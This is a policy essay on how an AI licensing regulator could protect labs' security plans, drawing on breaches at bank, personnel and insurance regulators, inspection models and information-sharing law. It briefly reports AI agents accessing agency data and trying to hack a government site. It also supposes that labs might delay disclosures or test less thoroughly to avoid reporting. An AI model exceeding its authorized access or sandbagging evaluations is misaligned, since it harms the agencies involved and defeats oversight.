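CISA's investigation found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. The files were encrypted and the intruder couldn't reach the keys, so the encryption seems to have protected them. But CISA did not send the letter until June 20. An intruder who had taken the plans would have had almost five months to use them before the plants knew. CISA also had to ask the plants to notify the people it had vetted, because it had never collected their addresses. Collecting less data usually makes a breach less harmful, but here it made people harder to warn.

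An intruder read staff email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, from about May 2023 until February 2025, when Microsoft noticed and alerted the agency. According to CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*, the intruder had access to more than 150,000 messages from 103 bank regulators. Two weeks after the discovery, the OCC announced that it saw no indication of any effect on the financial sector. In an April letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) admitted that the intruder had accessed supervisory information that banks had supplied.

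*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had paused electronic sharing with the OCC, and that some banks learned from the press how bad the breach was. The OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order and presumably less free to antagonize the agency, kept sending files. An AI licensee would be closer to Citigroup's position, since it could not operate without the regulator's approval.

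Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own weaknesses. Sources told Robertson and colleagues that banks also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, which can identify the secret targets of espionage investigations. One stolen mailbox could therefore expose both a bank's weaknesses and the people the government is investigating. The OCC had separate systems for receiving large or sensitive files, but the intruder still found plenty of sensitive material in ordinary email. An AI regulator could likewise build a secure system for security plans and still lose one to an intruder because an inspector had emailed it.

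An AI regulator might also collect personal files on lab staff, and the worst theft of such files was from the Office of Personnel Management. In 2015 the office discovered that intruders had spent about a year in its systems and had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The records included details of their debts and foreign contacts and, for 5.6 million of them, fingerprints. The office shut its online application system for more than three weeks, which delayed new clearances, and the Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing. Because the CIA kept its own personnel files elsewhere, China could have identified its officers by looking for embassy staff who were missing from the stolen files.

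In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and stole companies' financial results before publication. Traders used them between May and October to make more than $4 million. Some of the results were in test filings, which companies send in advance to check that a document will load properly. The SEC did not need these copies. It announced the breach only in September 2017, and the securities industry then pressed it to delay a planned database of every American share trade. The SEC went ahead, but in 2020 it agreed to leave out customers' social security numbers.

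### Cases from 2026

State insurance regulators lost data in June 2026 through their national association, the NAIC. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) reports that the association detected the breach on June 11 and disclosed it six days later. According to the NAIC, the hackers took public financial reports, credit ratings of insurers' investments, and some outdated logs and configuration files. The hackers also claimed to have personal data, but the NAIC denied this. By the end of the month the stolen data was online, according to Claims Journal's *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online* (2026).

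The European Commission is a more relevant victim, because its AI Office receives developers' unredacted security frameworks. In October hackers disrupted the Commission's payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) notes that this was the Commission's third disclosed incident of the year. The Commission confirmed the attack only on November 19, after POLITICO had reported it, and its spokesman said that publicising defensive measures could undermine them. Days later it emerged that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used the Commission's EU Academy (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). Nothing so far suggests that the hackers reached the AI Office's files.

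*DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a leak at the US Department of Homeland Security this autumn exposed contact details of intelligence staff, which could help a foreign service send them convincing messages. A month earlier, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported intrusions at American agencies by a developer's own software. A regulator of AI companies may therefore have to defend its files against its licensees' products, even if no licensee intends an attack.

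Nuclear secrets have mostly leaked through carelessness. In 2004 the NRC had to close its online library for a review after journalists found sensitive documents in it. In 2009 the Government Printing Office published a 266-page draft list of civilian nuclear sites that the government had prepared for international inspectors. The list was unclassified but sensitive, and included a map of where a plant in Tennessee stored uranium. No comparable leak from an AI oversight body seems to have become public, though these bodies are new and have held few secrets.

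These cases don't show how often regulators lose files in a normal year, because people write about the breaches that somebody noticed and not about the agencies that kept their files safe. The known cases are probably an undercount, since the OCC took 21 months to learn of its intruder and found out only because a supplier told it.

### People who are allowed to read the files

A regulator's own staff can do as much damage as a hacker. Charles Eccleston lost his job at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2010. Three years later, he went to a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell information about the agency. FBI agents posing as foreign officials paid him $5,000 for about 1,200 NRC email addresses, which turned out to be public. A court later sentenced him to 18 months in prison for a plot against Department of Energy computers. A former inspector who remembered how an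 AI lab guarded its weights would have far more valuable information to sell.

Most insider leaks are less dramatic. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau disclosed that an employee had sent confidential records on dozens of financial firms to a personal email account. Two years later, SIFMA told the Treasury, the bureau's inspector general found that the bureau still didn't properly limit which staff could see such records. The bureau also had no defined process for telling firms when it lost their records.

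Other insiders leak on principle. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024. Many people who work on AI risk have strong views about the labs. An inspector who thought a developer was recklessly vulnerable to theft might publish its security flaws to force it to stop, and thieves might exploit them before the developer responded.

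Secrets can also leak when a regulator's staff move to the firms it oversees. In 2014 Rohit Bansal moved from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Goldman Sachs, where he obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid more than $86 million in two settlements. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board that inspects its audits and obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019. A lab with a similar list could repair the servers that inspectors were about to test and neglect the others.

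Senior bank examiners generally must wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised. An AI regulator could impose the same rule, and a year would be long enough for access lists and many software settings to go out of date. But a security engineer who can double her salary at a lab may decline a government job that bars her from the best employers for a year afterwards. The regulator could pay her for that year, which would be worth the money if it could otherwise hire only people whom no lab wants.

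Officials can also misuse a plan without leaking it. A White House in dispute with a developer could search the regulator's files for a fault that would justify suspending its licence, or tell a friendlier company about its competitor's weaknesses. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with an AI developer's files. But according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), staff at CAISI, now CAISSI, were recently asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics worried that this could politicise the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

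Tax law has a good answer to this problem. After President Nixon's aides tried to use the tax authorities against his opponents, Congress restricted access to returns in 1976. A president who wants to see someone's return must personally sign a written request, and the White House must report such requests to a congressional committee. An AI statute could apply the same rules to security plans. They would delay access by a few hours in an emergency, but would make it much harder for a junior aide to get a file by telephone.

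### Counting the copies

Suppose that each copy of a plan has a 2% chance of exposure in a year, and that the exposure of one copy doesn't change the chance of another's. The 2% figure is invented, because nobody has the data to estimate a real one. Each copy has a 98% chance of staying safe, so the chance that ten copies all stay safe is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance that at least one gets out is about 18%, compared with about 4% for two copies.

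A secret can easily end up in ten copies. The developer has one, and the regulator may have five: in a database, a backup, two inspectors' laptops and an email attachment. A contractor, a state agency and two lawyers could have the other four. Over five years, the chance of exposure rises to about 64% with ten copies and 18% with two. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes a similar problem at the government's nuclear laboratories, where every new partner gives attackers another way to reach the companies' data without getting through the laboratories' best defences.

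These figures are for one plan. Pooling plans adds another danger. In a second example, five developers each keep one copy of their own plan, and the regulator may or may not hold a file containing all five. Each developer again has a 2% chance of exposure, as does the regulator.

| Outcome in one year | Developers only | With the regulator's file |
|---|---|---|
| A particular developer's plan gets out | 2% | 4% |
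| At least one of the five plans gets out | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Average number of plans exposed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All five plans get out | About 1 in 300 million | About 1 in 50 |

The regulator's file hardly changes the chance that at least one lab's security plan leaks, but it makes the worst case, in which all five leak, about six million times more likely. That case may well matter most for national security. A country that loses one lab's plan still has four labs whose defences the thief doesn't understand, and it can move sensitive work to them while the fifth rebuilds. If it loses all five, it has nowhere to move the work, and a foreign intelligence service can compare the plans and start with the easiest target.

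The figure of one in 300 million is not credible, though, because the developers' risks are not independent. The developers buy software from the same suppliers and compete for the same engineers. The flaw that let hackers into the NAIC also let them into more than 100 other organisations within about two weeks, according to SC Media. Products from one company, Ivanti, were involved in both the chemical database intrusion of 2024 and a breach at the European Commission in January 2026.

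Suppose that in one year out of a hundred a shared flaw exposes all five developers and the regulator together, and that each still has a total risk of 2%. The chance of losing all five plans is now about 1% without the regulator's file and 2% with it, so pooling only doubles the chance of the worst case. The 18% figure for ten copies also falls when their risks are linked. If all ten are on the same badly run server, the chance of exposure is the 2% chance that someone breaks into that server.

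Another reason to doubt the regulator's own 2% is that a foreign intelligence service decides how hard to try, and a file on five labs justifies more effort than a file on one. If this raised the regulator's yearly risk to 10%, the chance of losing all five plans each year would be at least 10%, however well the developers guarded their own copies.

### Inspection without copies

The best way to prevent a regulator from losing a document is not to give it the document. American bank regulators moved in this direction after the OCC breach. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank tells its examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests and the technical details of particular weaknesses. The examiners may then read the documents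 at the bank, view them on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary.

This is partly a return to an older practice. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* describes how examiners used to visit banks to inspect their records before the process became mostly digital. The new approach has a large exception, which is that examiners can still take a document for their records after reading it if their superiors agree that they need it. That is reasonable when a bank disputes a finding, but a cautious examiner may feel that she always needs the document.

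The financial industry would go further. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a joint paper by several trade associations, recommends software that runs on the firm's computers, records what the examiner views and prevents her from downloading or printing it. It says some subjects are better discussed without documents. It also advises firms not to share their most sensitive material externally, including the results of break-in tests and detailed network diagrams. Some firms already refuse to share such material, it reports.

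An AI regulator should agree to use viewing software to read a company's security information, but should not accept a refusal to show it. An inspector who can't see the test results has to take the company's word that its defences work. Talking to the security chief is not enough, because if he has misunderstood his own network, he will describe it wrongly in good faith.

Inspection without copies has drawbacks even when a lab cooperates. Inspectors have to travel, or work through the lab's software at the lab's pace. The software records every page they open, so the lab can learn what they suspect and fix or hide problems before they ask. The regulator could reduce this risk by having inspectors open many irrelevant pages too, though they would resent the extra work. A lab could also alter a document between visits, but the regulator could detect the change if it had stored a hash of the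 original.

Comparing labs also becomes harder. If three labs use the same faulty remote-management card, an analyst with all three plans on her desk would spot it in minutes, but inspectors who read the plans months apart might never notice. The regulator could keep just a list of which labs use which important products. The list would still be of some use to a thief, but far less than the plans.

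Inspectors' notes can also leak secrets. An inspector who copies a network diagram into her notebook has made a rough copy of a document she was supposed to leave at the lab. Her notes should contain conclusions, such as "north site matches its drawings; one serious fault, repair due in June". If she needed to know more, she would have to go back to the lab.

### Resident inspectors

If inspectors have to read everything at the lab, the regulator could station some of them there. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear power stations. They have offices on site, can enter most parts of the plant without arranging a visit, and normally move on after at most seven years so they don't get too close to the operator.

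A resident would be especially useful at an AI lab because access to the weights can change several times a day. She could see whether the lab follows its plan on ordinary days as well as on inspection days. She would need very few files at headquarters, and the OCC breach suggests that she could keep working if the regulator itself were breached.

The expense is small for the industry but large for the agency. If each resident costs $400,000 a year, including security checks and support, and six developers each have two, the total is $4.8 million, almost half of CAISI's annual $10 million. That covers only the developers' main offices. A lab may train its models in several data centres owned by other companies, and each data centre would need visits or its own resident.

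A resident inspector knows one lab extremely well, which makes her a good target for recruitment by foreign intelligence services and by the lab itself. Moving her to another lab after a few years would limit the risk of recruitment by the lab, but it would give her detailed knowledge of two competitors. It might be better to rotate her between a lab and a desk job at headquarters, with a different inspector taking over at the lab.

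### Protecting what the regulator must keep

The regulator cannot avoid holding some copies of developers' secrets. It needs evidence that will hold up in court if it wants to fine a developer, and investigators may need to consult a plan in the middle of the night after a theft.

The regulator could keep these files on isolated computers in a locked room. An intruder in the agency's email would then find none of them unless somebody had broken the rules. But staff would have to go to the room to work, could not easily search the files alongside their other records, and would be tempted to type up what they had read once back at their desks. The substitutes for normal electronic transfer are also clumsy, and inspectors can lose physical copies. S&P Global reported that banks' other options after the OCC breach included paper and flash drives, which were less efficient.

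Split custody means that nobody can read a file alone. The regulator encrypts the file and divides the key among three holders, for example itself, the developer and a court, so that any two of them can recover the key but one alone learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a simplified version, if the key is 7, the regulator draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right, so that it reaches 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each holder receives one of these three points. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the key, but countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

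If each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a year, the chance that at least two lose theirs is about 0.12%, or one in 850. The thief would still have to steal the encrypted file. But the protection stops when two holders unlock the file to read it. If the regulator needed the plans every week, there would nearly always be a readable copy on some screen. The method suits documents that the regulator hopes never to open, such as a full plan that it keeps in case of a theft. The court would need someone on call to release its share, or the developer could delay an investigation by not responding.

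The regulator could also split a plan by subject, with one office holding the building layouts and another the network diagrams. This needs no cryptography, but both offices could miss a weakness that is visible only when the layouts and diagrams are read together. For example, the office with the layouts might approve an unlocked cupboard because it doesn't know that the cupboard contains a connection to the servers that hold the weights.

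#### Keeping files for less time

CISA's chemical database held 16 years of submissions at the time of the intrusion. If a file has a 2% chance of exposure each year (an invented figure), keeping it for 16 years raises that chance to about 28%, compared with 0.5% if the agency deletes it after three months. Old files are less dangerous than new ones, but a building plan from 2015 may still be accurate.

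Short retention works best against a thief who gets in once and takes whatever is there, and less well against one who stays. The OCC's intruder had access for 21 months. With that much time inside an AI regulator's systems, an intruder could read at least one annual plan from every licensee, even if the regulator deleted each plan within a week. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators would want if thieves stole a lab's weights, such as what the lab had told the regulator two years earlier and whether an inspector had missed something. The National Archives has to approve federal agencies' schedules for destroying records, so an AI statute should set the retention period itself.

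#### Telling licensees about a breach

A duty to warn licensees is the cheapest remedy for leaks and probably the most neglected, though it doesn't prevent them. A lab that learns quickly that its plan is in the wrong hands can fix the listed weaknesses, change when it moves encrypted drives, and watch the accounts mentioned in the plan. It can't do any of this while its regulator is still working out what was in the stolen emails.

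Bank regulators require banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, but the OCC took far longer to tell banks about its own. SIFMA told the Treasury that some local examiners were still asking banks to send sensitive files through the usual channels after many banks had disconnected from the OCC's systems. In the July 2026 statement, the agencies promise notice of a material compromise within 72 hours. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026) describes this as significant because it gives the agencies an obligation like those banks already have.

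The promise is weaker than it looks. The 72 hours start only when the agency both has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has identified the affected banks. The OCC spent weeks identifying affected banks. The statement also gives banks no right they could enforce in court.

An AI law should require the regulator to send two notices. The first would go to every licensee within 72 hours of a credible suspicion of a breach, and the regulator might tell them only that its email was unsafe. The second would follow when investigators knew whose files the intruder had read. There would be some false alarms, and a licensee might tell a journalist or the intruder might realise that someone had noticed. The FBI should be able to ask for a short delay, with a judge's approval, but the regulator should not be able to grant itself one. The notices could stay confidential at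 first, which would also address the European Commission's worry about publicising its defences.

### Weak labs as the likelier leak

One reply to these concerns is that a thief who wants a lab's secrets will usually find it easier to steal them from the lab than from the regulator. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems aimed at sensitive details of its model designs. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that, after the alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers said AI companies needed tighter controls on what their employees can access. A thief inside a lab may also be able to take the model weights themselves, whereas a thief inside the regulator would get only information about how to steal them and would still have to carry out the theft.

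The reply is strong for badly defended labs but weak for well-defended ones. Suppose a weak lab's plan has a 10% chance of leaking in a year, and an inspection would halve this to 5%. If the regulator's copy has a 2% chance of leaking, the total risk falls from 10% to about 7%. A strong lab's plan might start with a 1% risk. Filing a copy raises this to about 3%, and even an inspection that removed all the risk at the lab would leave the regulator's 2%, which is more than the original 1%.

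If the regulator keeps no copy of the plan, the weak lab's risk falls to 5% and the strong lab's stays at 1% or less. Both labs are therefore better off if inspectors read the plan on site, as long as they find as many faults there as they would at headquarters. They would probably find more, because on site they can also test what the plan describes, such as whether a door is locked.

The regulator may not know in advance which labs have weak security, so it could begin by inspecting every licensee on site and copy a lab's file only when it needed the copy for a penalty or an investigation. It would need copies most often from the labs with the worst security, and those copies would be the most dangerous to leak. The regulator should therefore have the lab fix the faults before it takes a copy or, if it can't wait, leave the technical pages under seal at the lab.

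## Whether one agency can both advise and enforce

Inspectors who visit a lab will find some of its faults, but the lab's engineers know about many more, including some they haven't had time to repair. A government expert could often help with these, and could warn other labs that use the same product. But if the expert works for the agency that can suspend the lab's licence, the lab has a good reason not to report them.

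Suppose the head of security at the invented developer finds the old maintenance link before any inspector does. Repairs will take months, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that inspectors will notice the link before they are finished. If the regulator punishes reported faults as heavily as discovered ones, reporting the link turns a 30% chance of a penalty into a certainty. Reporting lowers her expected penalty only if the penalty for a reported fault is less than 30% of the penalty for a discovered one. The 30% is invented, and the calculation leaves out any help she might get by reporting. Still, a regulator that is bad at finding faults has to make the penalty for reported faults much smaller if it wants developers to report them.

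If labs can confide in a separate adviser that must keep their secrets, the regulator may renew the licence of a lab that the adviser knows is poorly secured. But if one agency does both jobs, it will be slow to punish a lab that bought a product the agency recommended.

The Commerce Department already has this conflict between advising and enforcing. Its testing centre, CAISI, depends on labs' cooperation, but in June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the think tank CNAS, Egan, Michaels and Withers expected voluntary sharing by AI labs to become insufficient as the labs had more to lose from openness. They wanted officials to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case it did. Compulsion would help officials get test results and incident reports, but it would help much less with an engineer's hunch that something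 is wrong with a server, because nobody can prove that she had it.

### What CISA 2015 protects

The main American attempt to let companies speak frankly about cyber threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, or CISA 2015, which President Obama signed that December. The Act is unrelated to the agency that shares its initials. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of attack and security vulnerabilities, and "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

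The first protection is a shield from liability for sharing an indicator in the way the Act prescribes. To qualify when sharing with the federal government, a company must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system, but a regulated company may also talk to its own federal regulator about a threat. A lab that took a new indicator straight to the NSA would probably fall outside the shield. The Act also lets companies exchange indicators with each other without breaking antitrust law. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), the shield extends to monitoring networks but not to operating defensive measures, so a lab that wrongly blocked a customer could still face a lawsuit.

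Indicators that companies share under the Act are exempt from FOIA and state records laws. Sharing them does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.

The third protection matters most for a regulator that also gives advice. No federal or state agency may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including by bringing an enforcement action. Agencies may still use indicators to inform new rules on the security of computer systems and to prosecute certain crimes, such as espionage and trade secret theft.

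The word "lawful" leaves a gap. If a licence required a lab to close every route around its login system, a lab that reported one might be admitting to a breach. The regulator could then argue that the limit didn't apply. Congress wrote the Act for companies that mostly had no cybersecurity regulator, so the question seldom came up.

The Act also suits a licensing regime poorly because sharing under it is voluntary. It gives agencies no power to demand information, and it does not let them withhold warnings from a company that has shared nothing. The Act would treat a vulnerability like the maintenance link as an indicator, but not a whole security plan.

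A 2022 law on cyber incident reports, which CustomsMobile reproduces, handles compulsory reporting better. It requires certain companies to report serious incidents to the agency CISA, exempts the reports from FOIA, and generally prohibits regulators from using information against a company if they obtained it solely through a report. The word "solely" is useful because it lets a regulator act on the same fault if it also finds it through an inspection. An AI licensing law could copy this prohibition almost word for word.

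### A law that keeps expiring

Some members of Congress distrusted these powers in 2015, and their concerns led to a sunset clause (Lawfare, 2025). The Act expired on September 30, 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026 (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before another funding law extended it to September 30, 2026. The latest extension runs out on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

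In early December the Act was therefore still in force but due to expire within days. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal for more than a year. He wants any such renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he accuses the agency CISA of having done. Legal protection for companies that report hostile servers therefore depends on a dispute about speech on social media.

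The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. An AI lab deciding whether to share secrets with the government for the first time would be such a newcomer, without the contracts and habits that Daniel's members already had. Daniel also wanted Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover distillation.

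The sunset clause preserves protection for information that a company shared before a lapse. But if a lab finds a flaw during a gap, its lawyers will probably advise it to wait before sharing, even though an attacker who has found the same flaw won't wait to use it. Senator Gary Peters proposed a bill that would have retroactively covered sharing during the 2025 gap. Retroactive protection is better than none, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely on a bill that hasn't passed.

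### GOLD EAGLE

On July 14, 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order requested. It is meant to coordinate repairs, which matters because a flaw is most dangerous when several people know about it and the software's maker hasn't yet fixed it.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that this sharing depends on CISA 2015's protections. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, was suing for records on the programme's legal basis and participating companies, and it had an interest in making the renewal deadline sound urgent. But the memorandum quotes a senior official's admission that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The deadline has since moved from September to December, but the problem is otherwise the same.

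In August Eric Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse faced deep scepticism and major challenges. One obvious challenge is staffing. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending out fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities it lists. He blamed smaller budgets and fewer staff for both. If AI models find flaws faster and the same few people have to sort through them, the backlog will grow.

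The June order told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse. The Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, so a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems would be telling the department that houses its supervisor. CISA 2015 limits how regulators can use shared information, which addresses that worry reasonably well for as long as the Act lasts. AI labs have less to fear from GOLD EAGLE, because the flaws they report are mostly in other people's software, and finding them is good publicity.

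### Pilots who confess to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped making the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and it still does so through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

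A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report with her name on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and may phone her with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to her, and remove anything from the report that could identify her. The FAA gets warnings about urgent hazards, and anyone can search the anonymous reports. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But if she produces the strip, it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection applies only if she reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

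Pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to NASA's reporting system, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The system clearly gets people to report, but it is harder to say how many crashes it has prevented. Nobody can use the reports to measure how common a danger is, because people choose what to report, and some report mainly to get the strip that proves they filed.

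The method would only partly transfer to AI labs. A report without a name could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a description of a computer cluster would often identify the lab that owns it. The strip would still work, since a lab could get a dated receipt for a fault it reported, and the regulator could agree not to punish a fault with a receipt. Individual engineers could also use it, for example after copying model weights to a server that wasn't on the approved list.

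### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose confidential reports were at issue in the *Critical Mass* case, is a different solution. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each nuclear station and then grades it. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn at a closed annual meeting who has done badly. INPO can't shut a plant. It influences its members because poor grades are embarrassing and because the industry's insurer requires membership and takes the grades into account.

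Over INPO's first two decades, unplanned automatic shutdowns at the average American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had their own reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns because each one costs them a lot of money.

One case suggests that frank advice isn't enough by itself. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the station's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company that ran the station a damning assessment, and senior executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who described the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought that INPO's influence depended partly on having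 the regulator behind it. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also both missed the damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

AI labs would have weaker reasons than nuclear utilities to be honest with each other. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most utilities had local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing its faults to another utility. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every reactor. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and engineers, and a lab will gain business if a rival loses its licence for three months. A theft of model weights could bring stricter rules for every lab, which gives them some common interest, but probably less than the utilities had.

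### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

The best recent test of whether labs will confide in the government concerned encryption, which keeps payments and messages secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of December 6, that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations had been going on since the summer.

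The government asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that all three did. One of its two anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had effectively stopped in November.

On December 2 the NSA publicly called for organisations to move quickly to newer forms of encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) connects the call to the companies' disclosures. The call came sooner than even the companies had expected, and the messages that week were confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the NSA and two other bodies announced the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and how cybersecurity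 experts struggled to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had been testing unreleased models and had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The White House circulated the statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called such cooperation essential.

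The labs told the government about something it might not have discovered for months, though no statute seems to have required them to, and the information stayed secret into the autumn. That is encouraging, but they were reporting how capable their models were. Admitting that any contractor could copy the weights would be much more embarrassing, and the case shows little about whether a lab would do so.

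The response also penalised candour. The NSA has no obvious legal power to stop a private company's mathematical research, but a request from it is hard to refuse. The companies had seen Anthropic lose both of its new models in June. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

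Not all the companies have objected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. He may well believe it, since good code-breaking tools would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he also has many reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. The joint statement is less deferential, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

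The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and get a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research themselves. A first look would raise another problem. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might prefer to use a new weakness for a while before telling anyone to repair it.

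CISA 2015 might cover what the labs reported, because a mathematical weakness in an encryption method is arguably a security vulnerability. If it did, the Act's limit on regulatory use might hinder the NSA. Agencies could use the reports to write rules on protecting computer systems, but would have trouble using them to restrict the lawful research of the labs that had sent them. However, the labs may not have invoked the Act, and this argument would not help them much against an informal request.

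A lab that next makes a discovery of this kind will know that disclosing it early can lead to an early halt. It could wait a few months to report it, or test its models less thoroughly so that it has nothing to report. There is no sign yet that any lab has done either, but either would be hard to detect.

### Choosing an arrangement

A licensing law could put advice and enforcement in one agency, split them between two agencies and restrict what information they can share, or leave the advice to an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

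| Arrangement | Candour | Speed | Risk of favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Low, unless reporting a fault greatly reduces the penalty | High, because whoever hears of a fault can order the repair | High, because the agency may defend its own advice or go easy on a lab that it has worked with closely |
| Two agencies with a barrier | High, if labs believe in the barrier | High for advice, lower for enforcement, because the enforcer often has to find the fault itself | Lower, because the enforcer has no advice to defend |
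| Industry body | High in a close-knit industry, doubtful among competitors | Low for routine reviews, though the body can send out warnings quickly | High, because members may protect each other or hold a newcomer to a stricter standard |

A single agency has the strong advantage of keeping together the few people who can judge whether a lab's defences would stop a foreign state. Splitting them into two teams might leave neither good enough. This makes the NRC's model of inspectors who also answer questions attractive, and a small country would probably have to use it. The United States has enough specialists for two teams, if it pays them.

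Britain has a working example of the barrier. Its National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations that hackers have attacked, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them for failing to protect personal data. Under a September 2023 agreement, the centre passes on what an organisation tells it in confidence only if that organisation consents. When setting a fine, the commissioner looks favourably on companies that sought the centre's help. The centre can keep these confidences because companies have a separate legal duty to report serious data breaches to the commissioner.

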